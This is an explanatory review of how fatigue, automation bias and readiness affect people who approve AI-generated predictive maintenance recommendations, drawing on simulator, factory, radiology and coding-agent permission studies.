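# Operator Fatigue and Readiness in Human Approval of AI Maintenance Recommendations

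## How a person signs off an AI maintenance recommendation, and what fatigue and readiness mean

Predictive maintenance means repairing a machine when its data suggest that a part is wearing out, instead of waiting for a breakdown or following a fixed calendar. Sensors measure things such as vibration, temperature and pressure, and software raises a warning when the readings drift away from the machine's past behaviour. Newer systems add a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, which combines the readings with repair records to write a diagnosis and propose a maintenance job. Someone at the plant usually has to approve the job before work starts. The recorded approval is the sign-off, and the operator, technician or engineer who gives or refuses it is the reviewer.

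A sign-off protects the plant only if the reviewer can tell a sound recommendation from a mistaken one. But machines run all night, and the people reviewing these recommendations get tired. One response would be a readiness check, in which the system estimates how fit the reviewer is to sign off before accepting the approval, and perhaps waits or asks somebody else. Whether that would help depends on how many mistakes reviewers catch when rested, how many fewer they catch when tired, and whether anyone can measure the decline soon enough to act on it.

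### A pump at 4:30 a.m.

In an invented example, a chemical plant cools a reactor with water from a pump and keeps an identical pump on standby. Shortly after 4 a.m., the vibration at one of the motor's bearings reaches 3.1 millimetres per second and its temperature reaches 62 °C. *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* (Alghtus, Gannan and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of limits for a real pump at a marine site: fixed engineering limits, and adaptive limits set at the 95th percentile of the pump's own past readings. If the invented plant does the same, and both readings are above the adaptive limits but below the fixed ones, they are unusual for this pump but within what its engineers normally tolerate. Crossing an adaptive limit is weak evidence of a fault by itself, because one in twenty past readings is above it by definition.

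The AI system predicts that the bearing will fail within days. It recommends switching to the standby pump and replacing the bearing at once. At 4:30 it sends the request to the on-call engineer, who is asleep at home. The engineer's phone shows the pump's name, the diagnosis, a confidence figure, a few sentences of reasoning, a small chart and a draft work order, with buttons underneath to approve or reject the request.

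Verification means looking at the other available evidence before deciding. A trend over several weeks would show whether the vibration rose gradually or jumped overnight. A frequency spectrum would show whether the vibration has the pattern that a damaged bearing produces at that shaft speed. Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic4PDM* that load, speed and surroundings can alter the vibration of a healthy machine, so the engineer might check the control log to see whether somebody changed the pump's speed at four o'clock. A bad cable or sensor can also look like a fault, so the engineer might ask the night operator to take a reading with a handheld meter. The repair history might show that a fitter worked on that bearing last week.

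Reviewing a machine by hand is not especially hard, but it is slow. O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data*, report practitioners' estimates that it takes 20 to 30 minutes per machine: about 5 in the maintenance records, 10 in the system that holds the sensor data and the rest in separate analysis tools. The AI system they built at IBM writes its summary in 15 to 30 seconds. This saves time, but the engineer receives a finished argument long before anyone could have checked it. That creates an obvious risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without adequately checking it.

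If the engineer approves the recommendation, it becomes a maintenance job. In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) studied predictive maintenance at a German car manufacturer and at a pump maker. In the highly automated workflow Herrmann describes, the system would respond to a warning by finding a time slot, assigning staff, obtaining spare parts and finally checking whether the repair worked. In the invented plant, the operator starts the standby pump, two fitters come in early, and the reactor has no backup pump until they finish.

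A refusal can take several forms. Herrmann's *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) uses a warning about a failing pump as an example. The operator may dismiss the warning, or let the pump run with a spare at hand to see whether the prediction comes true. The operator may also raise the alarm threshold for this case and test whether the higher threshold would still have caught earlier genuine failures, though this takes more work. Staff at the pump maker could also prepare a repair without starting it. For the engineer in bed, it may be sensible to order the bearing, keep the pump running and have someone take a reading at six, but an interface with only two buttons doesn't show that option.

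### What real recommendations look like

Products on sale in 2026 resemble the invented one fairly closely. Emerson's *Ovation AI Predictive Maintenance Agent* uses fixed rules to calculate a health score for pumps, fans, bearings and other plant equipment, and ranks the sensors that contributed to the score. Generative AI then writes an advisory that explains what is degrading, why, and what to inspect next. The agent cannot take control actions on its own.

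The IBM system labels each machine "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data", and adds an explanation, a prioritized list of recommendations and a confidence rating. It too is advisory. O'Donncha and colleagues evaluated it on about 1,500 machines at 14 sites, and it labeled a substantial portion "Not Enough Data". When practitioners overrode the system, it was mostly because they had local knowledge or knew of a coming change in operations. Probably the best argument for having a reviewer is that some of the facts that decide a case aren't in any database.

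Augury, a company that sells machine monitoring, documented a case involving a nearly new cooling-water pump at a beverage plant. Its sensors picked up extreme vibration in the first data they sent. The software diagnosed bearing wear with close to 90% confidence, and a human vibration analyst rated the pump as in danger and recommended new bearings as soon as feasible. The plant, which had a backup pump, took this one offline and replaced the bearings. Peak-to-peak acceleration, a measure of how violently the casing shakes, fell from over 25 g to 1.5 g. The case is limited evidence because it is a vendor's success story and the decision was easy, with a reading five to six times the level that suggests early wear.

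Harder decisions get less publicity, but AssetWatch, another monitoring company, describes one in which the AI flagged a possible bearing defect and an engineer traced the signal to electrical vibration. Without the engineer's review, the team could have replaced the wrong part.

Alarms give only a rough idea of how often AI maintenance recommendations are wrong, since an alarm is not yet a recommendation. Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation*, write that monitoring systems in the process industry miss few faults but raise many false alarms, with less than 20% of alarms considered informative. At the car plant that Herrmann studied, false warnings were the main problem in early testing. Every warning required an on-site inspection, and operators coped by collecting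 warnings and choosing which ones to inspect. Language models also introduce their own errors. Zhou and Patel (2026), in *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, built a system that recommends work orders for industrial chillers, and they list hallucinations (fluent but false statements) and misuse of software tools among the remaining problems.

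Better design can remove some of the errors. Shyalika, Patel and Sheth (2026), in *IndustryAssetEQA*, made a language model cite sensor evidence and estimate the risk before and after a proposed action. Ten experts judged a sample of 22 questions and answers, and the share of answers with severe overclaims fell from 28% to 2%. The test was offline and used existing datasets. In the planned deployment, recommendations that pass automatic checks go straight to the maintenance system, and people review the low-confidence ones. If that design spreads, reviewers will see fewer but harder cases.

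### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can approve a wrong recommendation, which is a commission error, or reject a right one. In the pump case, approving a wrong recommendation means the fitters open a healthy motor, the plant loses its backup for some hours, and the cause of the vibration remains. Rejecting a right one leaves a failing bearing in service, where it may seize and damage the shaft or motor.

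The miss rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer approves, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 recommendations arrive in a year and 20 of them are wrong. If a reviewer approves 5 of the 20 wrong ones and rejects 8 of the 80 correct ones, the miss rate is 25% and the false rejection rate is 10%. The two rates should be read together, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero but also rejects every correct recommendation. Similarly, a readiness check that only made reviewers more timid would lower the miss rate but raise the false rejection rate.

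It's also hard to find out which error occurred. After an approved repair, someone can cut open the old bearing and look for damage, but only if the plant keeps it. After a rejected recommendation, the plant has to wait to see whether the pump fails. A recommendation can also be only partly wrong. The diagnosis may be right but the urgency exaggerated, so the bearing does need replacing, but not at 5 a.m.

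### Four sources of fatigue

Fatigue here means reduced capacity to perform, and it has four sources that can occur together or apart.

Lost sleep is the most familiar cause of fatigue. It can come from one night awake or build up over a week of short nights. An engineer who has answered calls three nights in a row may be short of sleep even if no single night was especially bad.

The circadian low is the period in the early morning when the body's daily rhythm brings alertness to its lowest point, roughly between 2 and 6 a.m. for someone who normally sleeps at night. It occurs even after a good afternoon's sleep, and most night workers never adapt completely to their hours.

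Sleep inertia is the grogginess that follows waking. It usually fades within about half an hour, but it can last longer when someone wakes from deep sleep or is already short of sleep. On-call work adds this source of fatigue, and a plan based only on hours of rest would not account for it, because an engineer who slept well until the phone rang may still be groggy.

The last source of fatigue is working on a task for a long time. Attention declines as a person monitors or repeatedly checks something, at any time of day and even if they have slept enough.

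The engineer at home is certainly affected by the circadian low and sleep inertia, and quite possibly by lost sleep. If the request goes instead to a colleague in the control room who has been reviewing alerts since 10 p.m., that colleague has no sleep inertia but is at the same circadian low and has been doing the same work for six and a half hours. The two need different remedies. Twenty minutes awake with the lights on may greatly reduce the engineer's grogginess, while the colleague needs a break or a different task. Neither remedy shifts the circadian low, and only sleep makes up for lost sleep.

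### Readiness, competence and authority

Readiness is how well a qualified reviewer can judge a particular recommendation at a particular moment. Fatigue lowers it, and illness, stress or an interruption can too. Readiness also depends on the recommendation, so a tired engineer may be able to judge a reading of 25 g but not the ambiguous one from the invented pump.

The word "qualified" in that definition separates competence from readiness. Competence is the knowledge and skill that a reviewer brings to every shift, and it changes over months or years, whereas readiness can change within an hour. A well-rested novice still can't read a vibration spectrum. Authority is also separate, and means the organisation's permission to make a binding decision to approve or reject a recommendation.

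Plants can easily give someone the authority to approve a recommendation without the competence to judge it, or the reverse. In the highly automated workflow that Herrmann describes, a supervisor approves each step for a whole series of machines. The plant operators Herrmann interviewed expected this supervisor to lack the experience that comes from daily maintenance, and Herrmann adds that the monotony encourages too much trust in the AI. The night operator who can hear that the bearing sounds fine may have the competence but not the authority. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, similarly argue that telling operators how uncertain a system is does no good if they lack the authority to act on it. A readiness check can't fix either mismatch, and it could even hide one by certifying that a person is alert when that person should never have been given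 the decision.

Human Readiness Levels rate how ready a technology is for the people who will use it, not how ready those people are. The American standard ANSI/HFES 400 sets out the nine levels. Level 1 covers basic observations about human abilities and behaviour, level 6 covers a demonstration in a realistic setting, and level 9 covers successful use in operation with continued monitoring of human performance. Yalim and Handley (2025), in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, apply the scale to a machine-learning tool that ranks maintenance jobs. At level 1, for example, developers identify the maintenance records the model needs and study the tasks and limits of the engineers and managers who will work with it.

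The shipping classification society ABS recommends the scale for maritime systems. According to ABS's *Beyond Technology Readiness*, the US Army has adopted the standard, but there is still no unified method for measuring the levels. An assessment can account for fatigue through staffing and watch policies. However, the scale rates the technology, so a recommendation system at level 9 could still send its request to an engineer who has been awake for twenty hours.

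### What plants do with fatigue data now

Worker monitoring rarely informs operational decisions in real time, according to a September 2026 review by Pereira and colleagues. They reviewed research on worker monitoring and factory operations in Industry 5.0, a European label for manufacturing that adapts to its workers. They searched five databases for work from 2018 onward and selected a core of 39 peer-reviewed papers. They found no publicly documented and validated system that connects live estimates of a worker's state with changes to the work and with feedback from the worker.

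One research team fitted 43 manufacturing workers with wearable sensors, continuously predicted their physical fatigue and displayed a score on a dashboard. The team intended the score for scheduling work, but the dashboard had no way to turn it into an instruction that an operator or scheduler could act on. Physical fatigue is also less relevant here than mental fatigue, because judging a recommendation on a phone is mental work. Pereira and colleagues consider physical fatigue sensing mature, but they consider the sensing of mental load in industry much less developed.

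The survey leaves out proprietary systems, so a company could be running a readiness check without having published anything about it. Its search terms also focused on scheduling and task allocation, so it might have missed a study of approvals. But IBM's and Emerson's product descriptions are consistent with the survey's findings. Both describe systems that assess the evidence behind a recommendation, and neither mentions assessing the person who approves it. Readiness checks on maintenance sign-offs are therefore mostly a proposal, and much of the evidence for or against them has to come from simulators, the military, medicine and transport.

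## How often rested reviewers catch a wrong recommendation

At best, a readiness check gives a plant the judgment of a rested reviewer. That is worth waiting for if rested reviewers catch most wrong recommendations, but if they approve half of them, rest won't solve the plant's main problem. There seems to be no published miss rate for maintenance sign-offs, so any estimate has to come from studies of simulated control rooms, factory inspection, radiology and people who supervise AI coding agents. None of the experiments below was designed to tire its participants, who stand in here for rested reviewers.

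### Wrong diagnoses in a simulated control room

The experiments that most resemble a maintenance sign-off are more than a decade old. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. Valves could block, leak or stick open, and sensors could fail. When something broke, an alarm came on, an automated aid gave a diagnosis, and the student had to send a repair order. The student could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow readings and history graphs, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses. Checking was therefore much faster than the 20 to 30 minutes per machine that practitioners reported to O'Donncha and colleagues.

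In the first experiment, 56 students trained for half a day and passed a test on the system. Fourteen then worked without an aid, and the other 42 used one of three versions of it. The first version gave a diagnosis, the second gave a diagnosis and a list of actions, and the third gave a complete repair that ran as soon as the student confirmed it, which is essentially a sign-off. The experimenters told the students with an aid that it was reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours and got the nineteenth wrong.

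Eighteen of the 42 students (43%) followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, and the rate did not differ significantly between the three versions of the aid. Of the 14 students who had no aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so many of the 18 could probably have done so on their own.

The aid still improved accuracy overall. On the ordinary faults, students with an aid were right almost every time, while those without one were right 91% of the time. Across all 19 faults, including the commission errors, the averages were roughly 98% with an aid and 91% without. Most of the evidence on automation bias shows the same pattern, in which advice makes people more accurate on average but less accurate when the advice is wrong, and those are the errors a sign-off is meant to catch.

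The second experiment tested 88 new students, using only the version of the aid that carried out the repair on confirmation. Half the students saw the aid fail once at the start of the session. All of them then saw it give either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail earlier, 9 (20%) followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 (5%) of the 44 who had.

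These figures aren't strictly miss rates, because each student's result comes from a single wrong diagnosis at the end. They also vary a lot. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier report of the second experiment, reports that between 20% and 75% of participants in previous studies with this kind of task made a commission error, so there's no reason to expect one number for human reviewers in general.

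### Three routes to a commission error

Suppose the engineer in the invented plant approves the bearing replacement and the bearing turns out to be healthy. The engineer may never have opened the vibration trend, may have seen that it contradicted the diagnosis but decided that the AI probably knew better, or may have looked at it without taking it in.

Manzey and colleagues found all three. In their first experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to show it was wrong. Students who caught the error slowed down when a reading didn't fit the diagnosis, but those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right.

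That suggested inattention but didn't prove it. In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked the students what they had seen. Of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 6 had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other 5 had opened all the necessary readings, but 4 of them could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three of those 4 remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which is what they would have seen if the aid had been right, but the real flow was much lower. Only one student had noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, and could not give a clear reason.

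Eleven people is too small a sample to estimate reliably how common each route is. Deliberate discounting may also be more common in a real plant, where engineers often have grounds to distrust a sensor, than in the simulator, where the readings unequivocally contradicted the wrong diagnosis. Because reviewers can look at a reading without taking it in, a record of which charts they opened doesn't prove that they properly reviewed the recommendation. Such a record would have identified the six students who skipped readings, but it would have shown no fault in the other five.

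### Why checking declines when the AI is usually right

Manzey's group explains automation bias with two feedback loops. Each time the aid is right, the operator trusts it a little more and has less reason to check. If they check less and nothing goes wrong, which is likely when errors are rare, the habit grows stronger. A visible failure has a much stronger effect, reducing trust and giving the operator more reason to check.

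The rarer errors are, the less incentive reviewers have to check for them. Suppose, hypothetically, that verification takes 20 minutes and always exposes a wrong recommendation. If one recommendation in five is wrong, the reviewer finds an error for every 100 minutes of checking, on average. If one in a hundred is wrong, finding an error takes more than 33 hours. A reviewer who starts to skip checks is responding fairly sensibly to experience, so a reminder to stay vigilant probably won't do much.

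The experimental support for this account is uneven. In the first experiment, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, yet they kept opening about 93% of the essential ones. In the second, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow the wrong one than students who had seen 5. An earlier failure had a clearer effect. Students who had seen the aid fail later opened 97% of the essential readings, against 92% for the others, and they kept this up while their trust in the aid slowly recovered.

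A few hours in a laboratory may be too little time for complacency to build. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, review one of their own studies, in which reliance on wrong AI recommendations grew with repeated use. It grew even when people used the AI in short sessions spread over a longer period, so tiredness within a long session can't be the whole explanation. In two other studies, they found that people relied on the AI fairly appropriately in easy decisions but much too heavily in difficult ones. This is worrying for any plant that approves routine recommendations automatically and sends people the rest.

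A plant also gives its reviewers less feedback than the simulator did. A wrong repair order in the simulator left the alarm on, so the student soon found out. In a plant, if nobody notices that a repair was needless, it looks to the reviewer like another success for the AI. Having seen a failure helps, which is one argument for planting wrong recommendations.

### Inspectors and radiologists

Factory inspection takes place in a setting closer to maintenance, though the task is simpler. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) recruited all the available workers on one shift at a Siemens electronics factory. Each worker had 35 minutes to pass or reject 200 product images. Each image appeared next to a picture of a faultless product and an AI score from 0 (certainly defective) to 100 (certainly faultless). Some workers,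 chosen at random, also saw a heatmap marking where the AI located the defect. The team ran the same comparison with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

The researchers counted how often people overruled wrong predictions and how often they followed correct ones. Subtracting these rates from 100% gives the miss rate and the false rejection rate, respectively.

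| Reviewers in the experiments of Senoner and colleagues | Miss rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 13.6% | 6.5% |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Radiologists, score only | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 49.2% | 17.9% |

The factory workers' 3% is about the best result in this literature, but they could check the AI easily. All the evidence was in the picture, a correct example sat beside it, and a decision took about five seconds. An engineer who has to compare a vibration trend with a control log and last week's repair record has a harder task. Even so, workers who saw only the score were less accurate than the AI alone. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on faultless and defective products, was 88.6%, compared with the AI's 95.6%. They caught most of its errors but overruled it too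 often when it was right.

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, studied what happens when an AI correctly reports a fault but points to the wrong place. In two experiments, participants inspected images of chocolate moulds for faulty bars. A simulated AI always told them whether it had classified the mould as faulty, and in half of the experiment it also drew a box around the supposed fault. The boxes made people faster and helped when the AI had found the fault, but did harm when they marked an intact bar and the real fault was elsewhere. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often. Individuals differed a great deal, however.

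A maintenance recommendation can easily go wrong in the same way. The AI may correctly detect a fault in the pump but attribute it to the bearing when the cause is a misaligned coupling. The reviewer then opens the bearing's data, finds high vibration, and approves.

The best-known figures on automation bias in medicine come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 82% of cases after a correct suggestion and in 46% after a wrong one. For inexperienced radiologists the figures were 80% and 20%, so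 experience reduced the effect but left much of it in place.

Those numbers probably overstate the danger in ordinary practice. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answer. The numbers also compare results under correct and wrong advice, so the gap includes any benefit from the correct advice. Another study in Sánchez's review has a better baseline, because ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at those cancers less often and more briefly. The maintenance equivalent would be a machine labelled "Normal", which probably no one would examine.

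Large trials in real screening, by contrast, show that AI support can help. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, with the same specificity. The trial measured the net result, in which the AI's correct prompts outweighed its wrong ones. It did not measure how often radiologists corrected the AI.

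### What changed with newer AI

The aids in the older experiments gave a score, a box or a diagnosis from a short list. Current systems write their reasoning in fluent prose and are often better at the task than the person who checks them. Both changes could make a sign-off a weaker check, and the studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly suggest that they do, although few tested experts on their own work.

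Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, put together 1,886 questions that test knowledge, factual accuracy, and the ability to read long documents and detect deception. They collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. On the main test set, the model was right 69% of the time and the people's majority answer was right 50% of the time. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the items. A perfect system for choosing between them could have gained no more than that, and the best method the team tried gained 0.4 percentage points.

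The team then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy rose from 28% to 38%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model's own answer was correct, but only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where it was wrong. People also tended to focus on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

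Accuracy didn't fall when the model was wrong, so this isn't evidence that the suggestions did harm. But a plant keeps a reviewer mainly to catch the AI's mistakes, and the help did little in those cases. The participants were paid members of the public, and experienced vibration analysts might do much better. On the other hand, the model tested is already well behind the best ones, and as models improve, the remaining errors are likely to be ones that reviewers also find hard.

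Training does not seem to be a complete answer either. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For about half of them, the researchers had planted serious errors in the model's suggestions for three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately than the rest. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped somewhat. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be an ordinary tendency to defer to advice.

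### Approval fatigue

Software developers probably now give the most sign-offs. In manual mode, a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code works through a task by itself but asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

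A developer who is well rested and has not worked a long shift can still have approval fatigue after a month of harmless requests, and a check on their sleep would not detect it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) put much of the blame on the role itself, because the user is trying to finish a piece of work while also judging the safety of every step, often from long, technical output that appears faster than anyone can read it. Theirs is a position paper, not an experiment, but the description also fits the supervisor in Herrmann's highly automated workflow.

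According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

The 97% approval rate alone is very weak evidence about the quality of the review. Imagine two reviewers who each receive 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. One reads everything and rejects exactly those 30. The other rejects 30 at random and on average catches one dangerous request. Both approve 97% of requests, but the first misses none of the dangerous ones and the second misses about 97% of them. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests should have been refused. Anthropic says that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The 39% is just as hard to interpret, because a user may reject a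 sound plan in order to change the goal.

Anthropic therefore ran a test in which it knew the right answer. It hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

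There are reasons to discount this result a little. Anthropic published it to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers worked in an environment where none of their own files were at risk, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quick clickers from the start. But these factors would need to have a large effect to explain the result, since nearly nine in ten testers approved a command that should have made them stop.

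A maintenance engineer who receives three requests a week, each of which might shut down a pump, is in a very different position, so the 86% figure shouldn't be applied there. But the number of requests matters in both settings, and a plant that asks for approval of every minor inspection may be using up the attention its reviewers need for important cases. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

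### Do explanations help?

The most common proposal for improving sign-offs is to have the AI explain its recommendations. At the Siemens factory, heatmap explanations cut the miss rate from 13.6% to 3.1%. With the same kind of heatmap, the radiologists overruled the AI less often when it was right, which improved their overall accuracy, but they also accepted a larger share of its wrong predictions. That improvement would not help a plant mainly trying to avoid needless repairs, which needs reviewers to reject more of the wrong recommendations.

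*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles. People who received AI advice with explanations did clearly better than people with no help. The more relevant comparison is with people who received AI advice without explanations. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, which means the average person with explanations did better than about 54% of the people without them. The gains were largest in studies with a high risk of bias. In studies with a low risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

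An average like this can hide a few settings where explanations help a lot. The Siemens heatmap showed workers where to look, and they could then check the product at a glance. Sánchez suggests something similar for medicine: AI support helps most where the clinician can easily check a flagged spot, and least where checking the conclusion takes as much reasoning as reaching it. No one has tested this directly, but it fits the results here fairly well. If it is right, the few sentences of reasoning on the engineer's phone are a poor form of explanation, because they make the diagnosis sound plausible without making it easier to check. A frequency spectrum marked where a damaged bearing should produce a peak would be better, because the engineer could see whether the peak was there.

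Even then, the chocolate mould case is a reason for caution. An explanation that directs a reviewer's attention to one place takes it away from others, so the reviewer is more likely to miss a fault somewhere else.

### Asking for the reviewer's judgment first

Another remedy is to have the reviewer examine the readings and write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's recommendation. This should make it harder to approve a recommendation without checking the readings, and a reviewer who has already written "speed change, not bearing" has a reason to notice if the AI disagrees.

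*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence on a version of this idea. In the procedure it tests, a person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The team compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice using ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. The procedure was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

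The gain came from cases where the AI was right, in which the independent-judgment procedure beat ordinary advice by about 10 points. When the AI was wrong, it did about 12 points worse. If those figures held elsewhere, the procedure would be more accurate overall whenever the AI is right more than roughly 53% of the time, which is a low threshold. But reviewers would also approve more of the AI's mistakes.

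The way people handled disagreements with the AI explains this. Those who received ordinary advice tended to keep their own answers. They kept a correct answer 80% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted them, and adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it rightly contradicted them. The second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong.

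This stubbornness may be useful in a maintenance sign-off. The 80% suggests that a reviewer who has reached a correct diagnosis alone will usually stick to it, but the 34% suggests that the plant would also have more false rejections as a result. Berger and colleagues recombined decisions that people had made in other studies, so nobody in this comparison actually worked under their procedure. The procedure also needs a second reviewer in 22% to 49% of cases, which would be hard to arrange at 4:30 in the morning.

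Zhang and Reicherts describe a milder form that needs only one person. They compared two AI assistants for choosing investment funds. The first recommended funds outright, and the second asked for the user's plan and reasons, then commented on them. With the second assistant, people built slightly better diversified portfolios with fewer trades and worried less about whether to trust the AI. But they found it more work to use, and about half preferred the first. Airline pilots choosing where to divert a flight overrelied less on an AI that continuously pointed out problems at nearby airports than on one that recommended an airport, and they took about as long to decide.

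A full independent diagnosis would take the engineer 20 to 30 minutes, which is the time the AI was meant to save. The engineer can also guess part of the answer from the request, since the plant wouldn't have woken anyone for a healthy pump. A quicker version would show the trend and the spectrum first, ask for a one-line judgment, and then reveal the recommendation. This design is plausible for decisions expensive to reverse, but it still needs a trial with maintenance engineers.

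## What sleep loss and long sessions do to a reviewer

The case for a readiness check is based on the assumption that tired reviewers approve more wrong recommendations than rested ones. In the experiment that tested this most directly, tired participants approved fewer. Results from later studies only partly support that finding. The participants were students, drone operators and other military personnel working in simulators or at laboratory tasks, and none were maintenance engineers.

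### A wrong diagnosis after twenty hours awake

Manzey's group also tested sleep-deprived students on the space-capsule simulation that supplied the earlier figures on rested students. Thirty-two engineering students each worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another, a week earlier or later, from 4 to 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. Half had an aid that only gave a diagnosis, and the other half had the version that also carries out the repair once the user confirms it. In each session the students found faults by hand for 40 minutes, worked with the aid for two hours, and then worked by hand for another 40 minutes. The aid's diagnoses were all correct until the end of its last block in the second session, when it gave a wrong one. For half the students this was the daytime session, and for the other half it was the night session.

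Seven of the 16 students given the wrong diagnosis during the day followed it, compared with 1 of the 16 given it at night. The version of the aid made no difference.

The tired students also checked more. When the diagnosis was correct, students opened 97% of the necessary readings at night and 92% by day, and at night they took about three seconds longer to send a repair order. The seven who made the commission error by day had been checking less and less as the session went on. When the wrong diagnosis came, they opened an average of 62% of the readings they needed, while the nine who caught it opened all of them. Skipped checks therefore explain more of the errors here than in the group's first experiment with rested students, where most of those who went wrong had opened everything.

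The difference of 7 against 1 is large, but the counts are very small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p of about 0.04. If one more tired student had followed the aid, p would have been about 0.11. The 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to 30% for the night group and from 20% to 70% for the day group. The choice of rested comparison group also matters. In another experiment by the same research group, only 20% of rested students who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis. If the true rate at night were also 20%, at most one of 16 people would make the error about 14% of the time.

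Another weakness of the comparison is that the day and night commission errors come from two separate groups, whereas each student contributed checking data from both day and night. The groups also worked their sessions in opposite orders, so the students who got the wrong diagnosis by day had already worked a sleepless session with the same aid a week earlier. It's hard to say which way that would bias the result.

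The students were not severely impaired, either. On the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT), a simple reaction-time test, they were only about 5% slower before the night session than before the day session. One night without sleep doesn't seem to have made these students noticeably more gullible, but this result isn't enough to conclude that tiredness protects anyone.

### What the extra checking cost

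The tired students' care slowed them on one of their two side tasks. They had to confirm a communication link whenever an icon appeared and record a carbon dioxide reading every minute. By day, they responded to the icon faster when the aid was helping them. At night, their responses slowed as the session went on, even with the aid. Their carbon dioxide entries did not get worse. The students also rated the night session as taking more effort.

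In a control room, the side tasks might be monitoring the other alarms. A reviewer who gives a suspect bearing full attention at 5 a.m. could judge it correctly but be slow to notice a falling tank level. A readiness check that measured only the quality of the sign-off would not detect the delay.

The other problem appeared when students had to work without the aid for the last 40 minutes. Those who had used the automatic-repair version took considerably longer to find faults at night than by day, while those who had used the diagnosis-only version showed no such gap. During the two hours with the aid, users of the automatic version had worked as fast at night as by day, while users of the simpler version had been slower at first. So the aid that did more hid the effect of sleep loss better, and its users showed more of that effect once they had to work alone.

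This result is weaker than the one on checking. The difference between the two aids was barely statistically significant for the time taken to find a fault, and not significant for how well students kept the oxygen level in range. Students were slower at night, but the share of faults they diagnosed correctly did not fall.

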